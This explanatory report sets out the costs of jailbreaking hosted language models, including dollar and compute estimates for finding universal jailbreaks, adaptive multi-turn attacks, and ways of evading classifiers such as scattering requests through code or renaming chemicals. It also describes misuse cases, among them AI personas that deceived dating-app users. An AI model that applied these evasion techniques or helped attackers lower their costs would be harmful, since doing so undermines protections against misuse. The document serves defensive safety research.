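# Raising the cost of jailbreaks and AI misuse when attackers are many, anonymous and adaptive

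## Attackers, safeguards and the costs on each side

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, AI systems that write text and code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that helps an engineer test a network can also help a thief break into one, so providers use safeguards, which are any measures against misuse, from training a model to refuse certain requests to closing a customer's account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should have refused. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking, though each study sets its own threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a technique as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at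 least one domain.

No provider has a safeguard that stops every jailbreak. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in mid-2026, and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made partial progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), still describes complete prevention as probably impossible. The company says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. By that standard, a safeguard that someone eventually breaks may still have succeeded, depending on how much time and money the break took, who had those resources, and how much the safeguard burdened honest users.

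### How a request passes through the safeguards

A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API), so the provider can inspect its inputs and outputs. The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot see how others use it, and most of what follows does not apply to such models.

As a first safeguard, developers train the model on examples of harmful requests until it declines them. The newest models do this much better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But as ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* explains, training produces a statistical boundary between requests to answer and requests to decline, and a request phrased unlike anything in the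 training examples can land on the wrong side of it.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that read requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocked a request or answer, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice of the switch. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, works similarly, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answering blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An attacker who persuades the main model to comply but triggers a classifier therefore gets the weaker model's answer.

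Stacking layers in this way is called defence in depth, and ARI illustrates its benefit with a simple calculation. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through all five. But if the same disguise fools every layer, five layers let through the same 10% as one. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for disguises that fool every layer.

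Monitoring continues after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, after replying, receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It returns the type of harm, if any, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Because the comparison is with another AI system, these figures don't count misuse that both overlook. Monitoring at this stage also cannot take back an answer, so its value depends on what is then done about the account.

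In that last step, enforcement, OpenAI combines automated and human review and weighs severity and repeat behaviour, SC Media reported. It may block an answer, provide a less capable model or impose a ban. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky but hasn't banned. Access rules are another safeguard. Anthropic reserves Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions, mainly for organisations it has vetted.

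### Who the attackers are

The best public evidence on who misuses models comes from the providers that caught them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A China-based app studio ran more than 20 fraudulent dating apps on Claude. Over two weeks in April, its roughly 4,700 artificial personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. The report also covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a cybercrime group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. A Russian-speaking espionage operation, which the company links to state interests, targeted more than 20 organisations and used Claude to rebuild its malware each time a security product detected it.

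Attackers also include rival firms that practise illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a competing model on them. Anthropic attributes over 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

Would-be mass killers are the hardest group to describe because there are so few cases. Timm and colleagues cite lone actors who used models to plan shootings and bombings. Accounts of biological weapons misuse are still usually hypothetical. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a GPT-4-era proposal, describes a hypothetical small team without top expertise that would get stuck in the laboratory and uses a model for advice no human expert would agree to give. The biology cases in Anthropic's report are more ambiguous because they involve researchers, several of them in state-supported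 programmes, whose work could serve medicine or weapons. The company does not present these cases as proof of an imminent threat.

These cases don't show proportions, because Anthropic says it picked its most notable ones, and attackers who escaped notice are missing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, though again only those with enough detail to classify. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but better detection may explain some of the rise. The more useful finding here is that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, which suggests that lack of expertise no longer keeps people out of serious attacks as it once did.

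### Anonymous, many and adaptive

When users are anonymous, the provider can see an account but has to guess who is behind it. One researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu reached Claude from outside the supported regions through rented American servers, using a privacy-focused email service and an auto-generated username. Banning such an account may not stop its owner. Anonymity also makes honest customers harder to recognise, so strict rules restrict them too.

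Many people may be trying to get past safeguards at once, and one person's discovery can serve all of them. One person may also pose as many by running a large number of accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Conversely, many people can share one account. An account that Anthropic investigated over virus research turned out to belong to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

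An adaptive attacker changes methods in response to the defence. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days and later routed biology questions to more permissive models. Adaptation also undermines test results. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who tailored their methods broke 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. The original tests had reported failure rates near zero.

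### Work factor

Security engineers have long known that determined people break things, so they judge a system by its work factor, the effort an adversary must spend to breach it. By this measure, a lock that takes a thousand years to pick is good, even though it can be picked in principle.

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another only on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as total failures, although the second took ten times the effort. The researchers instead measure how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. In one family of small open-weight models, moving from the smallest version to one 14 times larger multiplied that figure by 20 for an attack that optimises the prompt mathematically, but by only 2.8 for one that tries ready-made templates.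 An attacker will use the templates, so the real work factor is set by whichever successful attack needs the least computation. The measure also leaves out skilled labour, accounts and the chance of arrest.

ARI sorts a defender's options into three kinds: making an attack more difficult, more expensive or riskier. They are easier to compare on one scale.

### A decision rule for attackers

An attacker who weighs gains against costs goes ahead if

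**qV − (S/n + U + A + pF) > W**

The left side is the expected gain from one use of a jailbreak, minus its costs. The right side is what the attacker could gain some other way. The values below are invented for an imaginary criminal who cares only about money.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a use succeeds | 50% |
| V | Value of a success | $2,000 |
| S | Search cost: money, time and skill spent before the jailbreak works reliably | $10,000 |
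| n | Number of uses that share the search cost | 100 |
| U | Cost of each use, such as model fees and labour | $50 |
| A | Cost of accounts, per use | $100 |
| p | Chance of punishment, per use | 0.1% |
| F | Penalty, expressed in money | $100,000 |
| W | Net value of the best alternative, per use | $400 |

The criminal's expected gain is $1,000. The costs are $100 for search, $50 for use, $100 for accounts and $100 for the risk of punishment, which total $350. That leaves $650, more than the $400 from the alternative, so the criminal goes ahead.

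If the provider blocks the jailbreak after 20 uses instead of 100, the search cost per use rises to $500, the net gain falls to $250, and the criminal takes the alternative. A classifier that cut the success rate from 50% to 35% would have the same effect. Doubling the chance of punishment would not, since it adds only $100. Quick blocking accomplishes little if jailbreaks are cheap to find. Timm and colleagues' lowest estimate for a leading model was about $58, or less than $3 a use over 20 uses.

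Simpler versions of this rule appear in the research literature. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is worthwhile only if its benefit, multiplied by the chance of getting past the defence, exceeds its cost. If an attack costs a tenth of what success brings, the defence has to stop at least 90% of attempts to make attacking no longer worthwhile. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race between attacker and defender to find a software flaw. Once the defender finds and repairs flaws fast enough, the attacker's best choice is to make no effort. This threshold is higher when the target is more valuable and lower when attacks cost more. Below it, a better defence can make an attacker work harder for a while, even though the chance of a breach does not rise, so an increase in attempts after a provider tightens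 its safeguards does not necessarily mean the provider made a mistake.

Jailbreaks often damage the abilities of weaker models, which reduces V. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that this loss shrinks as models improve, with almost none for the strongest model on most attacks. The tests used harmless biology questions, and losses persisted on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. V may therefore still fall somewhat in practice, but defenders should not count on it.

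The alternative, W, bases the rule on uplift, which is how much more a model helps an attacker than existing tools do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. Today the same output rates zero on the company's severity scale, because every scanner finds the flaw and W has changed accordingly.

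The rule leaves out the burden a defence puts on everyone else. A provider could drive q close to zero by refusing whole subjects. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake). A defence should have cost asymmetry, which means that it burdens attackers much more than it burdens the provider and honest users.

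### Denial and punishment

Most of the terms work through deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail or too expensive. Lowering q, raising S, U or A, and reducing the number of uses n all deter in this way. Only pF, the prospect of being caught and penalised, works through deterrence by punishment. The layers of defence described earlier mostly deter by denial, and ARI notes that they raise difficulty and cost without raising the risk of punishment.

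Redwood Research has proposed ways to both obstruct and punish people who try to misuse a model with dangerous biological knowledge. Users would show a passport before getting access and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Monitoring systems would pass the most suspicious queries to human experts, and anyone caught seeking help with a bioweapon would be permanently banned and referred to the FBI. The high price serves only to obstruct attackers. The passport check also obstructs them, by making a second account hard to get, and it gives prosecutors a name.

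For an attacker who can return tomorrow under another name, a ban only adds the cost of another account, so it belongs under A rather than under punishment. A separate question is how much an attacker's motives change the effect of either kind of deterrence, since someone who wants to kill many people may not care about prison at all.

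## What it costs to find a working jailbreak

In the decision rule, S is what an attacker spends to get a reliable jailbreak, and U is what they spend on each use after that. Researchers have quantified parts of both, variously in model fees, computation and hours of expert work. The results range from a few cents to months of skilled labour, partly because safeguards differ and partly because the studies measure different things.

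### A price in dollars

The most detailed dollar estimate comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit that published its method in July 2026. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker has a long list of candidate jailbreaks, tries them in random order and stops at the first that meets the study's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The attacker pays the provider's ordinary price for every attempt.

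Most candidates fail, so testing each one thoroughly would waste money. The imagined attacker starts with a cheap screen, trying each candidate on 8 harmful requests and dropping it unless at least 4 succeed. Eight requests are enough to sort candidates well. If requests succeed or fail independently, a technique that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing the screen, while one that works 20% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing.

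Candidates that survive the screen go on to confirmation, a test on 103 requests. A standard sample-size calculation shows that this is enough to tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and an 80% chance of recognising the better one. The 8 requests from the screen count toward the total, so each survivor needs 95 more requests.

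The attacker repeats this until a candidate passes, so the cost also depends on how common working jailbreaks are, which Timm and colleagues estimate from each candidate's measured success rate. Finally, they measure how many techniques the successful candidates share and raise the estimated cost when the overlap is large. Ten working jailbreaks that all rely on one trick amount to a single weakness, and the researchers consider a model with ten unrelated weaknesses easier to break.

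In simplified notation, the estimate is

**S ≈ c × [8 + r × (103 − 8)] × k × d**

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Price per attempt | $0.02 |
| r | Share of candidates that pass the screen | 5% |
| k | Candidates tried before one passes confirmation | 50 |
| d | Redundancy factor, which is 1 if the working jailbreaks have nothing in common | 2 |

With these values, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, or about 26 cents. Fifty candidates cost $12.75, and the redundancy factor doubles that to about $25. Without the screen, the attacker would run all 103 requests on every candidate and pay about $206 for the same result.

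Two of the terms are open to question. Because c is the price the provider charges, the provider could double its measured robustness by doubling its fees, without changing any safeguard. The redundancy factor is hard to justify for the attacker the researchers describe, who draws at random from a fixed list and so finds a working jailbreak equally soon whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Variety does matter to an attacker with a different list, because if only one trick works, that list may not include it. It also matters to the provider, who can't fix ten unrelated weaknesses with one change.

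### Four models, two outcomes

The FAR.AI team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the blocks rather than copying them, because providers tend to block prompts that circulate word for word. The blocks can be combined into more than 100 million candidate jailbreaks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester composed another 500 using their own judgement.

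The team tested the candidates in three rounds, using 8, then 24, then 72 requests per domain, and dropped those that failed after each round. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The test on 103 requests was part of the cost estimate only.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
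| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Cost by the formula, per domain (biology excluded) | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| The same without the screen | $719–$954 | $1,900–$6,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The simplest figures, the averages of $58 and $278, are what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The formula usually gives a higher price because it includes the cost of confirmation and gives less weight to near-duplicates and moderately reliable candidates.

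The choice of method can greatly change the estimated cost of a jailbreak. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, which makes cyber the model's weakest domain. By the formula, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search succeeded against Grok. Gemini is harder to break than Grok by either method, but the two methods lead to different conclusions about which domain a provider should repair first.

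Biology was an exception for the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either, so their bound in that domain is $14,200, the same as for the other two models. The expert had found ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, although the newer model was no better in the other four domains. A developer can evidently harden a model in one domain without hardening it in the others.

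Automated judges classified each attempt as a success or a failure. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, they missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true costs may be somewhat lower. The judges checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct, so a $58 jailbreak may still produce instructions that don't work.

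The cost estimates also depend on the formula's settings. For Grok 4.5, the median cost across domains is $122 with a screen of 3 requests, $164 with a screen of 8, and $323 with a screen of 30. The models ranked in the same order at every setting the researchers tried.

A larger omission from the price is the work FAR.AI's staff had already done to gather the building blocks and write the software that combines them. The price also excludes accounts, since the imagined attacker never gets banned. FAR.AI cautions in the launch announcement that the figures measure difficulty for someone with its tools, not what a jailbreak would sell for. In the decision rule, $58 therefore covers only the model fees within S, for an attacker with good tools and no particular skill.

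### Where the $14,200 bound applies

A search that finds no jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists, but the statistical rule of three puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 do. An attacker would then have to try more than 330 candidates on average, and Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at more than $14,200 in each domain. The true cost could be far higher, or infinite if the pool contains no universal jailbreak.

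That confidence applies only to an attacker who draws from the same set of building blocks in the same way. An attacker with a technique outside that set might succeed on the first attempt.

Citing OpenAI's system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks held up over long hacking tasks. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model after those repairs, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest very different costs. At an assumed $200 an hour, ten hours of a skilled tester's time costs $2,000, a seventh of FAR.AI's bound.

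FAR.AI also left out adaptive methods. All its attacks, even those with a follow-up message, were fixed in advance. Adapting to a model's responses requires a separate search against each target, and doing this for every candidate and every request would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive methods to be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop improving. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that look safest.

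*Proprietary Problems*, a study by the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. Single prompts succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2%) and GPT-5.4 (3%), but adaptive conversations succeeded 11% and 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% to 73%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates in adaptive conversations than with single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite's adaptive rate of about 8% was the lowest of all 15 models.

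These are success rates on individual requests, so they can't be turned into a price for a universal jailbreak. But they show that a ranking based on fixed attacks can change once attackers adapt. When FAR.AI checked its own ranking, it varied the formula's settings but not the kind of attack.

Results for particular models also age quickly. The July figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. In August, a separate security index in F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) agreed with FAR.AI's results, with Claude Fable 5 debuting at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 High third. The concern about persistent attackers has lasted longer than these rankings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical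 and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

### Counting computation

Model fees are a poor way to compare attack methods, because one attempt can take far more work than another. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many published comparisons let each method keep its own search settings, so a method may look stronger only because it had a larger budget.

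Ehghaghi and colleagues compare different attacks by counting the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) each one uses. A model performs roughly 2 × its number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters performs about 4 trillion operations to process 300 tokens. The researchers add up the operations performed by the model under attack, any second model that writes the prompts, and the model that judges the answers.

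The researchers use these totals to draw a risk-compute curve. Suppose an attacker gets one attempt at each harmful request in a test set. The share of requests that succeed and the average computation used give one point on the curve. Allowing two attempts gives a second point, further to the right and usually higher, and so on up to ten. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the first point where at least half of the requests have succeeded. If the curve doesn't reach that level within ten attempts, the researchers record the compute to 50% risk as infinite.

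For the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models, the compute to 50% risk was as follows, in trillions of operations.

| Kind of attack | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising the prompt mathematically | 20 | 400 | 20-fold |
| Having a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Trying ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

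The most compute-intensive attack evaluates 128 variations of a prompt at every step, and each one requires running the target model again, so most of the attack's compute grows with the size of the target. Templates need only one run per attempt. Part of the contrast also comes from including the judge's compute in the totals. The judge has 8 billion parameters whichever model is under attack, and its fixed compute makes up a larger share of the total for the lighter attacks, which limits their increase. However, the success rate of the compute-intensive attack also fell more as the target grew. After ten attempts, it succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest model and 73% against the largest, while templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

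Extra safety training didn't reliably make models harder to jailbreak either. Breaking a safety-trained version of Qwen3 with templates took 16% more computation than breaking the ordinary version. But mathematical optimisation, which never reached 50% success on the ordinary version, did so on the safety-trained one. The researchers suggest that the training covered natural-sounding prompts and left the model unprepared for strings that no person would write. Protection also varied by subject. Getting the safety-trained model to assist with harassment took about five times as much computation as getting help with cybercrime. An average across all subjects would hide the more vulnerable ones, such as cybercrime.

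FAR.AI and Ehghaghi's team measure different parts of an attacker's costs. FAR.AI estimates the cost of a technique that an attacker can reuse across a domain, which is S. In the computation study by Ehghaghi's team, the attacker starts over with each harmful request, so the figures are closer to U.

Those figures amount to very little money. The slowest attack took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor to work through 200 requests, and the other two took an hour or less. If renting the processor costs $1 an hour, the slowest attack costs at most 5 cents a request and the others at most half a cent. A 20-fold increase would raise half a cent to 10 cents, which is still negligible for the decision rule's hypothetical criminal, whose U is $50.

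The absolute numbers could be very different for leading hosted models, because the models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters and ran without separate classifiers or account bans. The study also allowed only ten attempts, so an attack listed as having infinite cost might have succeeded with more.

*Fair ASR* proposes a shared limit on calls to the target model rather than on computation. Counting calls may be more useful when the attacker uses a hosted model, because each call gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

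### What a jailbreak does to the answers

Jailbreaks can lower V, the value of a success, by making a model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. It arises because the model may have to decode a disguised request or follow pages of strange instructions before answering the question.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers gave models the same questions with and without a jailbreak to measure how much performance the jailbreak took away. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode disguised questions that weaker ones can't. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored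 Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

The difference is large enough to change an attacker's decision. The imaginary criminal expected $2,000 from a success and a net gain of $650 per use, compared with $400 from the best alternative. If the value of a success falls in proportion to test scores, the criminal would still go ahead after a 7.7% drop in scores, which leaves a net gain of $573, but would take the alternative after a 33.1% drop, which leaves $319.

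Jailbreaks reduced performance more on harder tasks. The average loss across all the models was 12.0% on the test that relied most on recalling facts and 21.8% on the one that required the most reasoning. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more. Since providers charge by the amount of text, an elaborate jailbreak can both raise U and lower V. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. The main tests were all multiple choice, so they may miss losses in quality that would show up in a long set of instructions.

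These averages probably overstate the loss to a capable attacker, who would choose one of the better jailbreaks. Some elaborate hand-made disguises reduced the newer models' ability by about a third, while prompts from an automated search reduced it by less than 5%. Penligent reports that the jailbreaks UK AISI found for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve its performance on public hacking tests. The loss therefore falls mainly on attackers who use weak models or clumsy techniques, who were already less dangerous.

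### From expert hours to computation

Testers have usually measured how hard it is to find a jailbreak for well-defended models by how long it takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. Testers eventually broke every system. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, and Davies attributes the improvements to companies' engineering work on safeguards.

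Expert time is expensive because few people have the skill and each can work on only one problem at a time. Software removes both limits. In FAR.AI's results, 77% of the expert's candidates on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 46% compared with about 2%. An expert candidate was therefore roughly 12 times as likely to succeed as a random one on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. But random search cost only $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini. The expert's skill couldn't have saved an attacker more than that in fees, and most experts would charge more for a day's work.

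Random search also found largely the same weaknesses as the expert. Across the domains of the two weaker models, the expert's success rates closely tracked those of the random candidates (a rank correlation of 0.93). An attacker with the right software needs little expertise against models like these. Neither approach succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so people who can invent a new technique still have the advantage there.

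But a new attack method can also be automated. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated search had beaten leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's classifier and $210 for OpenAI's, but the search followed months of research and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

The search cost includes both the months of research, which an attacker pays for once, and the few hundred dollars of queries, which they pay for every time. The cost per jailbreak is therefore the development cost divided by the number of jailbreaks the tool finds, plus the running cost. Suppose a tool takes $90,000 of skilled work to build and $300 per jailbreak to run. Someone who needs a single jailbreak pays $90,300, while a group that uses the tool to find 100 jailbreaks pays $1,200 for each. Automation is therefore little help to a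 lone attacker who has to build the tool, but it greatly helps an organisation with many targets or anyone who gets the tool from somebody else.

The human skill that goes into such tools can cost little. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a platform run by Gray Swan where about 15,000 security specialists compete to break AI systems. One of them, a security engineer who started for fun, entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or at most $10 a challenge. Gray Swan uses the competitors' attempts to train Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks a system to find weaknesses, which it sells as a service to defenders. A criminal group could train a similar agent, but it would first need comparable data, which Forbes BiH considers Gray Swan's main advantage.

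Providers have an advantage over attackers in using automated search, because they can run it before release, on their own computers and with no risk of a ban. A jailbreak that costs an outsider $58 in fees should cost the provider less. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses this easy to find are also easy to patch, and that a provider could scale up the same method to produce millions of examples for training its safeguards. The low cost of jailbreaking Grok and Gemini may therefore reflect the effort their developers put into defence more than the power of the attacks.

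The provider has the larger task, since an attacker needs only one working jailbreak. If the 6.3% success rate of the random candidates on Grok 4.5 held across all possible combinations, that model would have more than 6 million universal jailbreaks. No company could block that many one by one, so the provider would have to fix the weaknesses they share.

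## What safeguards cost the provider and honest users

Even when nobody attacks, the provider pays for a safeguard's computation and staff, and honest customers lose time whenever a classifier blocks harmless work. They lose more if the provider delays or withdraws a model. Few figures on these burdens are public, but Anthropic has published some for successive versions of one family of classifiers it built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

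### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers using a constitution, which is a written list of what a model may and may not help with. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. It includes permitted uses to limit false positives. The researchers had a language model write sample requests and answers from both halves of the list, then added variety by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them as jailbreaks. One of the classifiers trained on these samples checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

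The study's main results come from two separate systems. The first was a prototype that prioritized robustness above all else. In a two-month bug bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a technique that by itself got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was hardly viable as a commercial product.

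The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with it took 23.7% more computation than running the model unguarded. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this rise was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The bounty participants never attacked this system, so their 3,000 hours of attempts are little evidence of how well it would have held up.

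In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over one week attacking a version of Claude protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. The system held for five days, and then four participants got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would not have one. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired them on a live service.

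Covering more subjects makes false positives more common. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the rise they measured for chemical weapons alone.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Each of the two 2025 classifiers checked only one side of the conversation. An attacker could evade them by scattering a harmful question through computer code for the model to reassemble, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single exchange classifier that replaces the pair and reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often as in the old pair, but it needed 50%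 more computation.

To bring the cost down, the researchers built a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one, which decides whether to block it. The average cost is

**cost per exchange = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check**

In the cascade, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second check takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange took about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, compared with 1 unit for running the larger classifier on everything. The full system cut compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the earlier exchange classifier because the researchers also used newer models and more efficient software.

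When the first check flags an exchange, the exchange goes to a second check instead of being refused. If the first check wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the second can clear it, and the student never finds out. The provider can therefore make the first check very sensitive. It has to be, because a jailbreak that the first check misses never reaches the second.

The first check accounts for 0.33 of the cascade's total cost of 0.43 units (77%), so further savings had to come from that check. Halving the share of escalated traffic would only reduce the total to 0.38 units, while a free first check would reduce it to 0.10.

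Cunningham and colleagues designed a first check that adds very little computation. It is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal values that the main model already computes while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The final system runs a probe first and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so it uses around 0.055 units per exchange. This is an eighth of what the previous cascade used, in line with the saving the researchers report.

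The probe also improves the second check, which averages the probe's score with the larger classifier's. Two separate classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. The probe's mistakes overlap less with a classifier's, so an attacker has to find a disguise that gets past both.

### Comparing the versions

Anthropic puts the extra computation for the final system at about 1%, against 23.7% for the 2025 version. The first figure is relative to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, and the second to that needed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computation. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison by setting the computation used by their version of the older classifiers to 100.

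| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

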